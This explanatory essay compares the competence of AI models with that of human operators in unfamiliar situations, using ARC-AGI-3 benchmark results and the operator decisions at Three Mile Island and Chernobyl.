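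When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest scores, from December, come second-hand from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a technology news site, which reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

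These scores all come from what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model, which controls the tools it can use and what it remembers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. A second arrangement, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The difference is large:

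| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

OpenAI had already complained about this in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official harness, which The Decoder attributes to the loss of the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level on the official harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels on OpenAI's own. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons need a common set-up. Both points are reasonable. The range of conditions such a system can handle depends on both the model and its surrounding software, and changing the memory settings can alter that range as much as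 changing the model.

Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 test have risen similarly. The test uses visual puzzles, all of which people can solve without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the competition scored 24%. Faisal reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%.

Much of the progress on the ARC tests has come from models that reason through a problem before answering. Language models that answered directly from their training still did poorly in March 2026 on the first and easiest of these tests. A model that reasons can try a rule and replace it if it fails, which a rocket following a fixed rule cannot do.

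ARC Prize also compared efficiency. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient and acknowledges that it was wrong. The median excludes people who gave up or failed, so the comparison doesn't show how often people succeed.

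ARC Prize describes a "more binary-like pattern" in leading models, in which a model that has worked out how a game operates usually plays it about as efficiently as a person. This suggests that failures on unfamiliar problems have become rarer but not more gradual.

### From puzzle games to plants and roads

These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned systems can never handle new situations. They also weaken any argument for human control that treats the failures of older, rule-based software as typical of all automation. Horowitz and colleagues based their warning largely on such software, and a model that can infer the rules of a new game is not limited in the same way.

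It is much harder to infer how such a model would perform in a power plant. ARC Prize itself stresses that the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and closed-ended goals, and that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. The games are also turn-based, so nothing changes while the player thinks, but conditions in a reactor or on a busy road keep changing, and a correct answer may be useless if it arrives a minute late. Exploring a game carries little risk because a bad move wastes only one action, whereas an operator who tries an unfamiliar control just to see what it does could wreck the plant.

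A more fundamental difference is that everything in an ARC-AGI-3 game is new, so a player has every reason to start exploring, whereas in many real failures the situation looked normal. A model that relies on backgrounds labels a cow on a beach as a camel, and Ariane 5's software could not detect that it was on a different rocket. A high score shows that a model can solve a new problem once it starts looking for new rules, but is much weaker evidence that it will notice when a familiar problem has changed.

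Success in one kind of unfamiliar task also may not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, scored 29.8% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The figures appear to come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison. If they are right, systems are also improving quickly at physical tasks, but from a much lower starting point.

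Even a perfect score would be far too little evidence for a dangerous plant. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 unfamiliar situations, an engineer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, because a system that fails once in 10,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The trials would also have to be representative of the surprises that will occur at the plant, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

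Rapid improvement creates a problem for the people who supervise these systems. Operators learn from experience where a machine tends to fail. When a new model or a fleet-wide update changes where it fails, some of that knowledge goes out of date, even if the new version fails less often.

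## What did the operators at Three Mile Island get wrong, and why?

People who argue that human operators fail as badly as automated systems usually start with Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, its second reactor, TMI-2, lost much of its cooling water and part of its core melted. An automatic safety system had started replacing the water within about two minutes, but the operators cut its flow by more than 90 percent. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, found that the core would have escaped damage if they had left the system alone. Most of the operators' reasons for acting as they did came from their training and instruments, and investigators disagree about how much to blame them.

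### How the reactor stays cool

In a pressurised-water reactor such as TMI-2, pumps circulate water in a loop through the core, where nuclear fuel heats it, and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called feedwater. The steam from the feedwater drives the turbine. The water in the first loop is also hot enough to boil, but very high pressure keeps it liquid. A tank called the pressurizer maintains that pressure. It holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and the cushion shrinks or grows as the water in the loop expands or contracts. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets steam out. If that valve sticks open, an operator can stop the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

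A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% as much as before the shutdown. If the pressure drops far enough, the cooling water starts to boil without getting any hotter.

### The first two and a half hours

The accident began at about 4 a.m., when the feedwater pumps stopped while the reactor was running at 97% of full power. A crew had been clearing a blocked filter in the feedwater system, and water had probably leaked into the air lines that work the filters' valves.

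| Time since the pumps stopped | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine shuts down | Automation |
| Under 8 seconds | The relief valve opens as pressure rises | Automation |
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction | Automation |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but sticks open | Equipment failure |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | Automation |
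| 4½ minutes | One emergency pump goes off and the other drops below 100 gallons a minute | Operators |
| 5½ minutes | Steam bubbles begin to form in the reactor loop | None |
| 1 hour 14 minutes | Two of the four main coolant pumps go off | Operators |
| 1 hour 41 minutes | The other two coolant pumps go off | Operators |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The block valve closes and the leak stops | Operators |

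Emergency feedwater pumps also started automatically, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators, which boiled dry in under two minutes. An operator, Craig Faust, opened the valves after eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

Cutting back the emergency injection did far more harm. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the water in the loop. Some left through the stuck valve and some through a drain line that the operators were using because they thought the loop was too full. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have supplied three times that at full flow, but they could not keep up at less than 100 gallons a minute.

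Shortly after 5 a.m. the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were moving a mixture of steam and water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and pipes, so they turned the pumps off, as their training required. This ended the forced flow of water through the core. By 6:15 the top of the core was uncovered. The metal around the fuel grew so hot that it reacted with the steam and produced hydrogen, some of which exploded in the reactor building that afternoon.

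People also stopped the leak, although accounts differ about whose idea it was. During a telephone conference at about 6 a.m., a representative of Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the reactor's supplier, asked whether the block valve was shut, and somebody went to check. Edward Frederick, the operator who had cut back the injection, testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing the valve, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. Nobody restored full injection for almost another hour, and then it ran for only 18 minutes.

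The President's Commission could not tell how much fuel had melted, and one estimate it reported ranged from none to a few tons. When engineers opened the reactor vessel years later, they found that roughly half of the uranium had melted. The operators' failure destroyed the reactor, but very little of the dangerous material escaped from the building around it. The plant released 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor loop. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, reviewed the investigations in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*. It noted that several studies had found that the accident demoralised the population but had a negligible effect on people's physical health.

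The important events for comparing people with automation came between two and four and a half minutes into the accident. The emergency pumps started because the pressure had dropped, which did not require locating the leak. They would have protected the core even with the relief valve stuck open, but the operators misdiagnosed the problem.

This is strong evidence that people can do worse than automation in an emergency, but weaker evidence that people and automation fail equally in unanticipated conditions. The emergency pumps were designed to replace lost coolant, so they were working inside their competence envelope while the operators were outside theirs. In the notation used earlier, the accident provides evidence about *b* for people but not for the pumps.

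### Why cutting the flow seemed right

The operators' main evidence was the rising water level in the pressurizer. They had learned to keep that level within limits and above all not to let the tank fill completely, which the industry calls "going solid". A full tank has no steam cushion, so pressure becomes much harder to control and can damage the system. Frederick later said the rapid rise had convinced him that too much water was being injected and that the loop would soon be solid.

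The water level in the pressurizer was misleading because the leak was at the top of the tank. As steam escaped there, the pressure in the tank fell and water surged in from the loop. Once the water in the reactor began to boil, the steam took up space and pushed more water into the tank. Similarly, when someone opens a shaken bottle of fizzy drink, foam fills the neck while the bottle loses its contents.

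Neither the operators' training nor their procedures covered a rising water level with falling pressure. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at 4:45 a.m. and was as puzzled as the crew, because he had never seen the two together.

No instrument measured the water level in the core itself. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow (1981) reports in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that a B&W official was reluctant to encourage such a gauge even after the accident, saying it would make other problems worse.

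The operators also believed that the relief valve had closed, because a light on the control panel had gone out. The light was there because the same valve had stuck open at TMI-2 about a year earlier. But the light showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal, not whether the valve had moved.

The operators could have learned that the valve was open from the temperature of the pipe below it. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the pipe had been well above 130°F throughout, so the crew no longer saw a hot pipe as much of a warning. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F and took them for heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. Perrow thinks the operators probably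 misread the display because the higher figure did not fit what they already believed.

The operators also had to think while more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident, according to the President's Commission, and they had no way to suppress the trivial ones. One shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit, even on ordinary days. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed. Some of the most relevant indicators were on the back of the panel. Faust later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. After an incident in April 1978, an operator had complained to his superiors about the control room, but the company had done nothing.

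The written procedures were little help. The one for a stuck relief valve left out the fact that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve. Such gaps arose because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required companies to analyse accidents with a single failure, whereas this one had several. The NRC had also concentrated on large pipe breaks, which unfold too fast for operators to do much, and had paid little attention to small leaks, where operators' decisions matter a great deal.

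The error is understandable, but the crew had enough information to avoid it. Falling pressure with a steady temperature pointed to a leak. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm showed that water was collecting in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building, and the building soon began to heat up. Frederick then heard by telephone that the sump held more than six feet of water and confirmed it on the control room computer. He recommended turning off the sump pumps because he did not know where the water came from and did not want to send radioactive water out of the building. His recommendation was careful, but for two hours nobody in the room concluded that the water came from the reactor.

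In Reason's terms, cutting back the injection, which destroyed the core, was a mistake. The feedwater valves were more likely left closed through a slip or lapse. Someone may have forgotten to reopen them after a test two days earlier. Leaving the block valve open for weeks while the pipe was too hot broke a written rule, and managers had let it happen. Only the decision to cut back the injection is good evidence about how people cope with surprise.

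The failure was less abrupt than Ariane 5's. The crew kept believing something false for more than two hours, and any of several people could have corrected them in that time. But the extra time helped less than one might expect, because Kunder and the other experienced people who joined the crew were also slow to see the problem.

### The same error at Davis-Besse

Another crew had already done the same thing. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open on a B&W reactor at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio. The pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency injection. There were no serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9% of full power and someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes.

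The similarity between the Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island incidents makes it harder to blame the accident on the quality of the Three Mile Island crew. Two crews in different states, running reactors of the same make and design, saw the same misleading signs, relied on the pressurizer level, and responded in the same way. This suggests a common-cause failure in people. However, the Davis-Besse crew did find the stuck valve in time, and no automatic system found it for them.

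Perrow counts at least 11 failures of this type of valve at other plants before the accident. These could show roughly how often crews coped, but he does not describe what the operators did in most of them.

An engineer whom B&W sent to Davis-Besse recognised the danger. He warned his colleagues that operators had cut the injection too early, and wrote a memo proposing that the company alert every plant with the same equipment. His superior took up the matter and stated that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that such an event would have uncovered the core. Perrow follows the warning through the company:

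1. The superior circulated a memo. One engineer responded, but he had misunderstood it and dismissed it.
2. The memo went to the customer services division, which dealt with anything that might interrupt a plant's operation. The manager there said he had passed it to two subordinates, neither of whom remembered seeing it.
3. Months later a colleague caught the manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager replied in passing that there was no problem. The colleague could not tell whether he meant no problem of a solid system or no problem of an uncovered core, and left it there.
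4. After the accident at Three Mile Island, B&W quickly sent the memo to all the plants concerned.

One reason for the delay was that some B&W experts, and at least one at the NRC, also feared that continued injection would make the loop go solid. The operators' error came from a concern that still divided specialists who had months to think about it.

Others gave warnings independently. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, described the combination of rising level and falling pressure in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977 and B&W the following April. B&W took nine months to reply that it had considered these matters. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An NRC inspector pressed the issue for about five months without result, then bypassed his superiors and met two of the agency's commissioners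 one week before the accident. The President's Commission found that the NRC's own published account of Davis-Besse, headed "valve malfunction," did not mention that operators had interrupted the injection.

None of this reached the crew at TMI-2. Colleagues elsewhere in the industry had found the gap in the crew's knowledge 18 months earlier, so they had anticipated an event that the crew had not.

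### Competing explanations

B&W blamed the operators. The NRC's investigators took a similar view, concluding that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed the procedures for a loss of coolant. The President's Commission answered that for more than two hours the operators did not realise they were losing coolant, so they had no reason to think those procedures applied. The procedures were also inconsistent and misleading.

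The Commission called inappropriate operator action "the major factor" that turned a small incident into a serious accident. But it also cited poor training, confusing procedures, a failure to learn from earlier incidents and a badly designed control room, and was convinced that these problems made an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable".

There is no contradiction between these two statements. One explains what happened on a particular morning, and the other concerns what happens when many plants run for many years with the same defects. Suppose that in each year of a reactor's operation the chance of such an accident is 1 in 400 (an invented figure). The chance of at least one accident in *n* reactor-years is then:

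1 − (399/400)^*n*

That comes to about 63% after 400 reactor-years and 95% after 1,200. American plants had already accumulated more than 400 reactor-years when the accident occurred. The President's Commission pointed out that, based on the figures in a major official safety study from 1974, the industry should have expected an accident like this by then.

"Inevitable" here means that a small yearly risk adds up over the years. Better training or a better control panel would reduce the yearly risk, and the Commission clearly thought both were possible.

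Perrow goes further and argues that this was a "normal accident", one that arises from the nature of the system and that no amount of training or good design can rule out. In his later book on the subject, he writes, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

In normal accident theory, a normal accident requires two conditions, interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Book Review* (1985), in a Columbia University journal, explains that interactive complexity means failures in different parts of a system can combine in a sequence that nobody can reliably predict and that may remain uncertain even afterwards. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next. PSNet, a US government patient safety site, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that must finish within a certain time once started.

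TMI-2 fits the first condition well. A leaking filter valve, a misleading light, a pipe that was always hot and two closed feedwater valves were each minor problems, but together with the stuck relief valve they baffled experienced engineers.

The second condition, tight coupling, fits less well, because the plant was tightly coupled for the first few minutes but much less so afterward. Perrow points out that the steam generators in B&W's design can boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in some others, and at TMI-2 they did. After that, the crew had more than two hours in which closing one valve or restarting two pumps would have saved much or all of the core. The President's Commission likewise describes small leaks as slowly developing accidents.

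The theory also leads to a dilemma about who should be in control. An online *Book Review* of Perrow's book explains that operators must be free to act promptly on their own judgement when interactions are unpredictable, but tight coupling requires central control because one operator's action affects everyone else's task. An organisation that is good at one is likely to be bad at the other. If this is right, it gives little support to either side of the argument over whether human operators fail as badly as automated systems, because operators may not understand what is happening and designers cannot write rules for combinations they have not imagined.

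Perrow's most persuasive point is about what counts as an error. Nobody investigates when operators depart from procedure and things go well, so the record contains only the departures that ended badly. The decision to cut the injection became an error only once people knew what kind of leak it was, and the crew had to make that decision before they could know. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened, makes the right choice look easier than it was. Perrow also cites a report by the Essex Corporation, a consultant to the NRC, which attributed the human errors to poor equipment design, information, procedures and training rather than to any deficiency in the operators.

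Perrow is less persuasive when he argues that the accident could not have been prevented. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins answers that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense and that management failures readily explain it. The general approach he prefers emphasizes failures to communicate information. Hopkins suspects that a wish to take the blame off front-line operators motivates Perrow's theory, and notes that a management explanation does this equally well. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also argues that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are badly defined.

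On the missed warnings, Perrow writes that the NRC received about 2,000 event reports a year and that nobody can act on them all. A warning stands out from the rest only after an accident, when investigators know what to look for.

That is a fair defence of someone who overlooks one report among thousands, but not of what happened here. The B&W engineers identified the exact error, explained why it was dangerous, proposed a simple remedy and repeatedly asked for an answer. Engineers and officials in two other organisations reached much the same conclusion. The company needed only to send out a memo, which it did soon after the accident. The evidence favours Hopkins's view that this accident was preventable. Another combination of faults might still have caused a different accident at some other plant, but Three Mile Island cannot establish that.

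Other critics accept much of Perrow's description but reject his pessimism. *Beyond Normal Accidents* credits the theory with recognising how difficult complex systems are, but calls it "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. According to *High reliability organizations*, the systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that better engineering and organisation can deal with them.

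The record since 1979 is inconclusive. Perrow expected about 16 more serious accidents or near-accidents in American plants within five years. Three Mile Island is still the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power, but people can take a near-accident as proof either that disaster was close or that the defences worked.

An independent inquiry that the NRC commissioned from a law firm also concluded that the main problem was the management of complex systems rather than technology. GAO found that the investigations differed in depth but were generally consistent. Most of the disagreement is about what to call the cause. Few people dispute that the operators cut back the injection because of what they had learned and what their instruments showed.

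The cause matters to the parity argument because it affects the remedy. Davis-Besse makes it doubtful that the trouble lay with these particular operators, which a company could fix by hiring better ones. If the trouble lay in what the industry had taught them, a company could correct the training and keep the operators in the control room. Automation would have been subject to the same organisational failings, because the companies and regulator that ignored the warnings would also have specified the automatic rules.

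### What changed afterwards

The industry started a new training programme after the accident. After discussions with the NRC, B&W arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did. Previously, a reactor could keep running while the turbine was off, which saved the owner money but relied heavily on the relief valve. Perrow calls the early reforms useful but minor.

The President's Commission thought that a few fairly cheap changes to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. For instance, the panel at TMI-2 displayed pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the two together meant the water was turning to steam. GAO reported that the NRC had acted or planned to act on the investigators' recommendations, which included setting explicit safety goals.

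Procedures were harder to correct. On 5 April 1979 the NRC required plants with B&W reactors to keep at least two main coolant pumps running after emergency injection began. On 26 July it told them to turn the pumps off. In August, its report on the accident listed the TMI-2 crew's failure to turn the pumps off sooner as a possible violation. The NRC had needed four months of study to conclude that the pumps should be turned off, a decision the crew had faced during the emergency.

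Immediately after the accident, the NRC also ordered operators never to override automatic safety systems, and to keep injecting water regardless of the pressure and temperature limits on the reactor vessel. It soon modified the order. According to Perrow, B&W's new instructions on injection proved dangerous when operators followed them at another plant several months later, and the revised version was close to the one used before the accident. An absolute ban on overriding the pumps would have saved the core at TMI-2, but it would also have prevented operators from cutting the flow when a loop really was too full.

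## Did the operators or the reactor design cause the Chernobyl accident?

Early on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. Like Three Mile Island, the accident is a standard example of how badly operators can fail. That summer, Soviet experts blamed the crew for breaking a series of rules. Investigators later found that some of those rules had never existed, and that the reactor's emergency shutdown could cause a power surge.

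The two main international accounts come from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The panel wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, after Soviet experts presented their version of events at a meeting in Vienna. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revised the panel's view of the causes. It also contains a 1991 report by a Soviet state commission, which is more detailed and sometimes disagrees with the panel.

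### How an RBMK reactor works

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. Uranium atoms in the fuel split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Blocks of graphite slow the neutrons so they split uranium more readily, and water flowing past the fuel carries away the heat. Operators control the reaction by moving neutron-absorbing rods in and out of the core.

Water absorbs some neutrons, but steam absorbs far fewer. When more water boils in an RBMK, more neutrons survive to split atoms, so the power rises and boils still more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor that behaves like this has a positive void coefficient. Other effects can cancel it out, mainly because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons. As a simplified example, suppose that each extra megawatt of heat leads, after all these effects, to a further *k* megawatts. The total rise is then:

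1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The rise settles at about 0.67 megawatts if *k* is −0.5 and at 2 megawatts if *k* is 0.5. If *k* is 1 or more, the power keeps climbing until something else stops it. According to the panel, the overall effect in an RBMK was negative in normal operation but positive on the night of the accident.

The designers had underestimated the danger. They calculated that if the core lost all its water, the reaction would speed up at first and then die out. Later calculations, some done before the accident, showed that it would keep speeding up out of control. The Soviet commission found no measurements or calculations of the void coefficient below half power, and the designers had set no lower limit on the power at which the reactor could run.

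The operating reactivity margin measures how much control-rod absorption is left in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 rods. At full power the margin was supposed to be at least 26, unless the chief engineer agreed to less, and the operators had to shut the reactor down at once if it fell to 15. They thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across a very large core. Nobody had told them that a low margin also strengthened the effect of steam and weakened the emergency shutdown. The control panel didn't display the margin. A computer about 50 metres away calculated it from some 4,000 readings, which took 10 to 15 minutes.

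The control rods also had a design fault. Most had a length of graphite below the absorbing section, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn. When a rod was fully withdrawn, this graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started to move down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before much of the absorbing section had entered the top of the core. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to push out the water below it, and a rod took 18 seconds to go in completely. Engineers call this fault the positive scram effect (a scram is an emergency shutdown).

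### The test and the surge

A nuclear plant that loses its electricity supply still has to pump cooling water through the core. According to the trade magazine NEI, the Chernobyl test was meant to show whether a turbine could briefly power the pumps as it slowed down. The plant had run similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and planned to run this one just before a maintenance shutdown on 25 April.

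The Soviet commission in INSAG-7 reconstructed the sequence from the plant's logs and recordings:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Operators start to reduce power. The margin is 31 rods. |
| 03:47 | Power is 1,600 megawatts, half the maximum. |
| 14:00 | Operators disconnect the emergency core cooling system for the test. The controller of Kiev's electricity grid asks for a delay. |
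| 23:10 | Operators resume the power reduction. The margin is 26 rods. |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops from about 500 megawatts to 30 during a switch between automatic controllers. |
| About 01:00 | Operators have raised power to 200 megawatts and steadied it. |
| 01:03 and 01:07 | Operators start a seventh and an eighth cooling pump. |
| 01:22:30 | The margin is 8 rods, according to a calculation made after the accident. |
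| 01:23:04 | The turbine's steam valves close and the test begins. |
| 01:23:40 | An engineer presses the emergency shutdown button. |
| 01:23:43 | Power passes 530 megawatts and alarms go off. |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates a burst fuel channel, and the rods' drive mechanisms lose power. |

The delay and the sudden drop in power made the reactor harder to control. When a reactor's power falls, xenon-135, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, builds up for several hours. To keep the reaction going, the operators have to withdraw control rods, which lowers the margin. After the drop at 00:28, the crew withdrew so many rods that the margin fell well below the minimum of 15, and even then the reactor reached only 200 megawatts instead of the 700 in the test plan.

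Below a tenth of full power, the operators also had no dependable instruments inside the core, and the ones outside couldn't show how the power was distributed from top to bottom. INSAG-7 estimates that an operator in this position might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. The crew had little or no experience of running a reactor at low power with xenon spread unevenly through it.

During the test, four of the eight pumps ran on electricity from the slowing turbine, and the flow of water through the core fell by 10–15%. For 36 seconds, every reading stayed within its expected range and the operators had no need to intervene. The engineer then pressed the emergency button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

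According to the commission, the rods slowed the reaction at the top of the core while their graphite ends sped it up at the bottom. Fuel at the bottom overheated and burst its channels, and the escaping steam sped up the reaction further. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two burst channels. The pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne cover, breaking the remaining channels and jamming the rods about halfway down.

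Chernobyl had no full containment building. Fallout reached countries from Finland to South Africa, as Meshkati (1991), in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*, notes, whereas the building at Three Mile Island held in nearly all of the dangerous material. The severity of an accident is therefore a poor measure of how badly its operators performed. (The commission cautions that nobody had seriously studied how much a containment building would have helped at Chernobyl.)

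### Did the shutdown really cause the surge?

The commission is confident that pressing the button started the accident, while the panel says only that inserting the rods was "probably a decisive contributory factor". The Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific oversight of the reactor, compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the one involving the rods fitted. But a 1990 study by the institute that designed the reactor concluded that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and that something else, such as a failure of the pumps, must have contributed.

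The calculations are extremely sensitive to their starting assumptions. In another study, varying the initial distribution of power by no more than 20% changed the calculated power 6.5 seconds after the shutdown began from 31 to 64 times the starting level. With a starting level of 200 megawatts, those results are about 6,200 and 12,800 megawatts, or roughly two and four times the reactor's maximum. Such a sensitive model can't rule out the rods as the sole cause, and by 1991 nobody had produced comparable evidence for the alternatives.

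The panel argues that it doesn't much matter which weakness came last, because a pump failure or a burst channel could have triggered much the same accident. That is reasonable for engineers who have to fix all the weaknesses. It matters more when comparing people with automation, because if the rods caused the surge, a protective system destroyed the plant. Physicists had observed the rods' effect in tests more than two years earlier, so the fault was real whether or not it came last that night.

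### The charges against the crew

The Soviet delegation in Vienna attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. The panel found this plausible but could not check the rules itself. Meshkati quotes INSAG-1's conclusion that the root cause lay in "the so-called human element".

The delegation left out the fault in the rods, which some Soviet specialists had already identified. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director that the design of the core, not the operators' actions, had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Later that month, a group of experts from the power ministry also listed the rods among the causes, but officials at two high-level meetings in June blamed the accident entirely on the staff. The panel says INSAG-1 would certainly have been different if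 the panel had known this.

By 1992 most of the charges looked much weaker. The verdicts in this table come from the panel and the Soviet commission, both in INSAG-7:

| Charge | Against the rules? | Did it contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Ran with too low a reactivity margin | Yes | Yes, but for reasons the crew had never been told |
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | No, but it departed from the test plan | Yes, low power made the reactor less stable |
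| Let power fall to 30 megawatts | Unclear, because the cause is unknown | Yes, the recovery required withdrawing more rods |
| Ran all eight cooling pumps | No, but the flow through some of them exceeded a limit | Disputed |
| Disconnected the emergency core cooling system | Disputed | No |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | No, the procedures required this at low power | No |
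| Disabled the automatic shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They did not disable it, but left it on a less sensitive setting than the rules required | No |

Only the low margin was both a clear breach of the rules and a clear cause of the accident. No rule banned running the reactor below 700 megawatts, although the panel thinks there should have been one. The belief that such a rule existed came from remarks Soviet experts made in Vienna.

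The crew had blocked a protection that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. Leaving it on might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier, at the start of the test, because it worked by inserting the same control rods. Blocking it had seemed especially damning because INSAG-1 stated that this protection would have saved the reactor.

The panel and the commission disagree about whether the operators were allowed to disconnect the emergency cooling system. The panel says they could do so with the chief engineer's approval, which they had. The commission cites another procedure that required the system to be ready for use. Both agree that disconnecting it didn't affect the accident, but the panel still criticises the plant for running at half power for about 11 hours without it.

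They also disagree about the pumps. The panel argues that the high flow brought water into the core close to boiling point, so a small rise in power would produce a lot of steam. The commission thinks that running eight pumps, if anything, held the surge back. Dyatlov (1995), the plant's former deputy chief engineer, also rejects the panel's explanation in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*. He writes in NEI that he pointed out the error to the head of the IAEA in 1987. A Soviet court had convicted him over the accident, so he had a personal stake in the question, but the commission's view partly supports him on this point.

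The older explanation still circulates. An undated fact file from the European Nuclear Society states that the accident happened because the crew switched off safety systems to carry out a test. The evidence in INSAG-7 indicates that none of those systems would have prevented it.

The designers had broken rules as well. Soviet standards required them to prove that a reactor was safe if its power coefficient could become positive, to provide alarms for dangerous conditions, and to make sure the emergency system would stop the reaction quickly. The commission found that the RBMK met none of these requirements. The designers had also failed to list these departures from the standards, as the standards required.

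### What still counts against the operators

The panel still faults the crew, calling some of their actions "most ill judged". Its most serious criticism is that when they couldn't reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot instead of stopping while someone assessed the new conditions. It adds that with nearly all the rods withdrawn, the emergency shutdown would have been too slow even if the rods had been sound.

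This criticism is fair, because the crew didn't need to know about the graphite to realise that the test was no longer going to plan. They had nearly an hour between the fall in power and the start of the test, far longer than operators get in most emergencies.

Shutting the reactor down before the test also carried risk. The commission believes that from about 00:30 an emergency shutdown could have damaged the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. The written procedure for an ordinary shutdown required operators to reduce power to 160 megawatts and then finish with either the automatic controls or the emergency shutdown button. A more cautious crew that skipped the test and followed this procedure might still have destroyed the reactor.

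The low margin is harder to excuse, because the rule was explicit. The commission assumes that staff broke it deliberately on the morning of 25 April, when they ran the reactor with a margin of 15 rods or less for more than six hours. But the evidence is mixed. The computer's figure that morning left out 12 rods, as an engineer noted in the log. The procedures didn't cover what to do when the calculation was unreliable, and they didn't list the margin among the important operating parameters.

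In Reason's terms, running below the margin on 25 April was probably a violation, while going ahead with the test at 200 megawatts was a mistake, because it rested on a misunderstanding of the reactor. The two are connected because people find it easier to break a rule when they believe it serves convenience rather than safety, and the operators had reason to think that a low margin would only make the power harder to balance.

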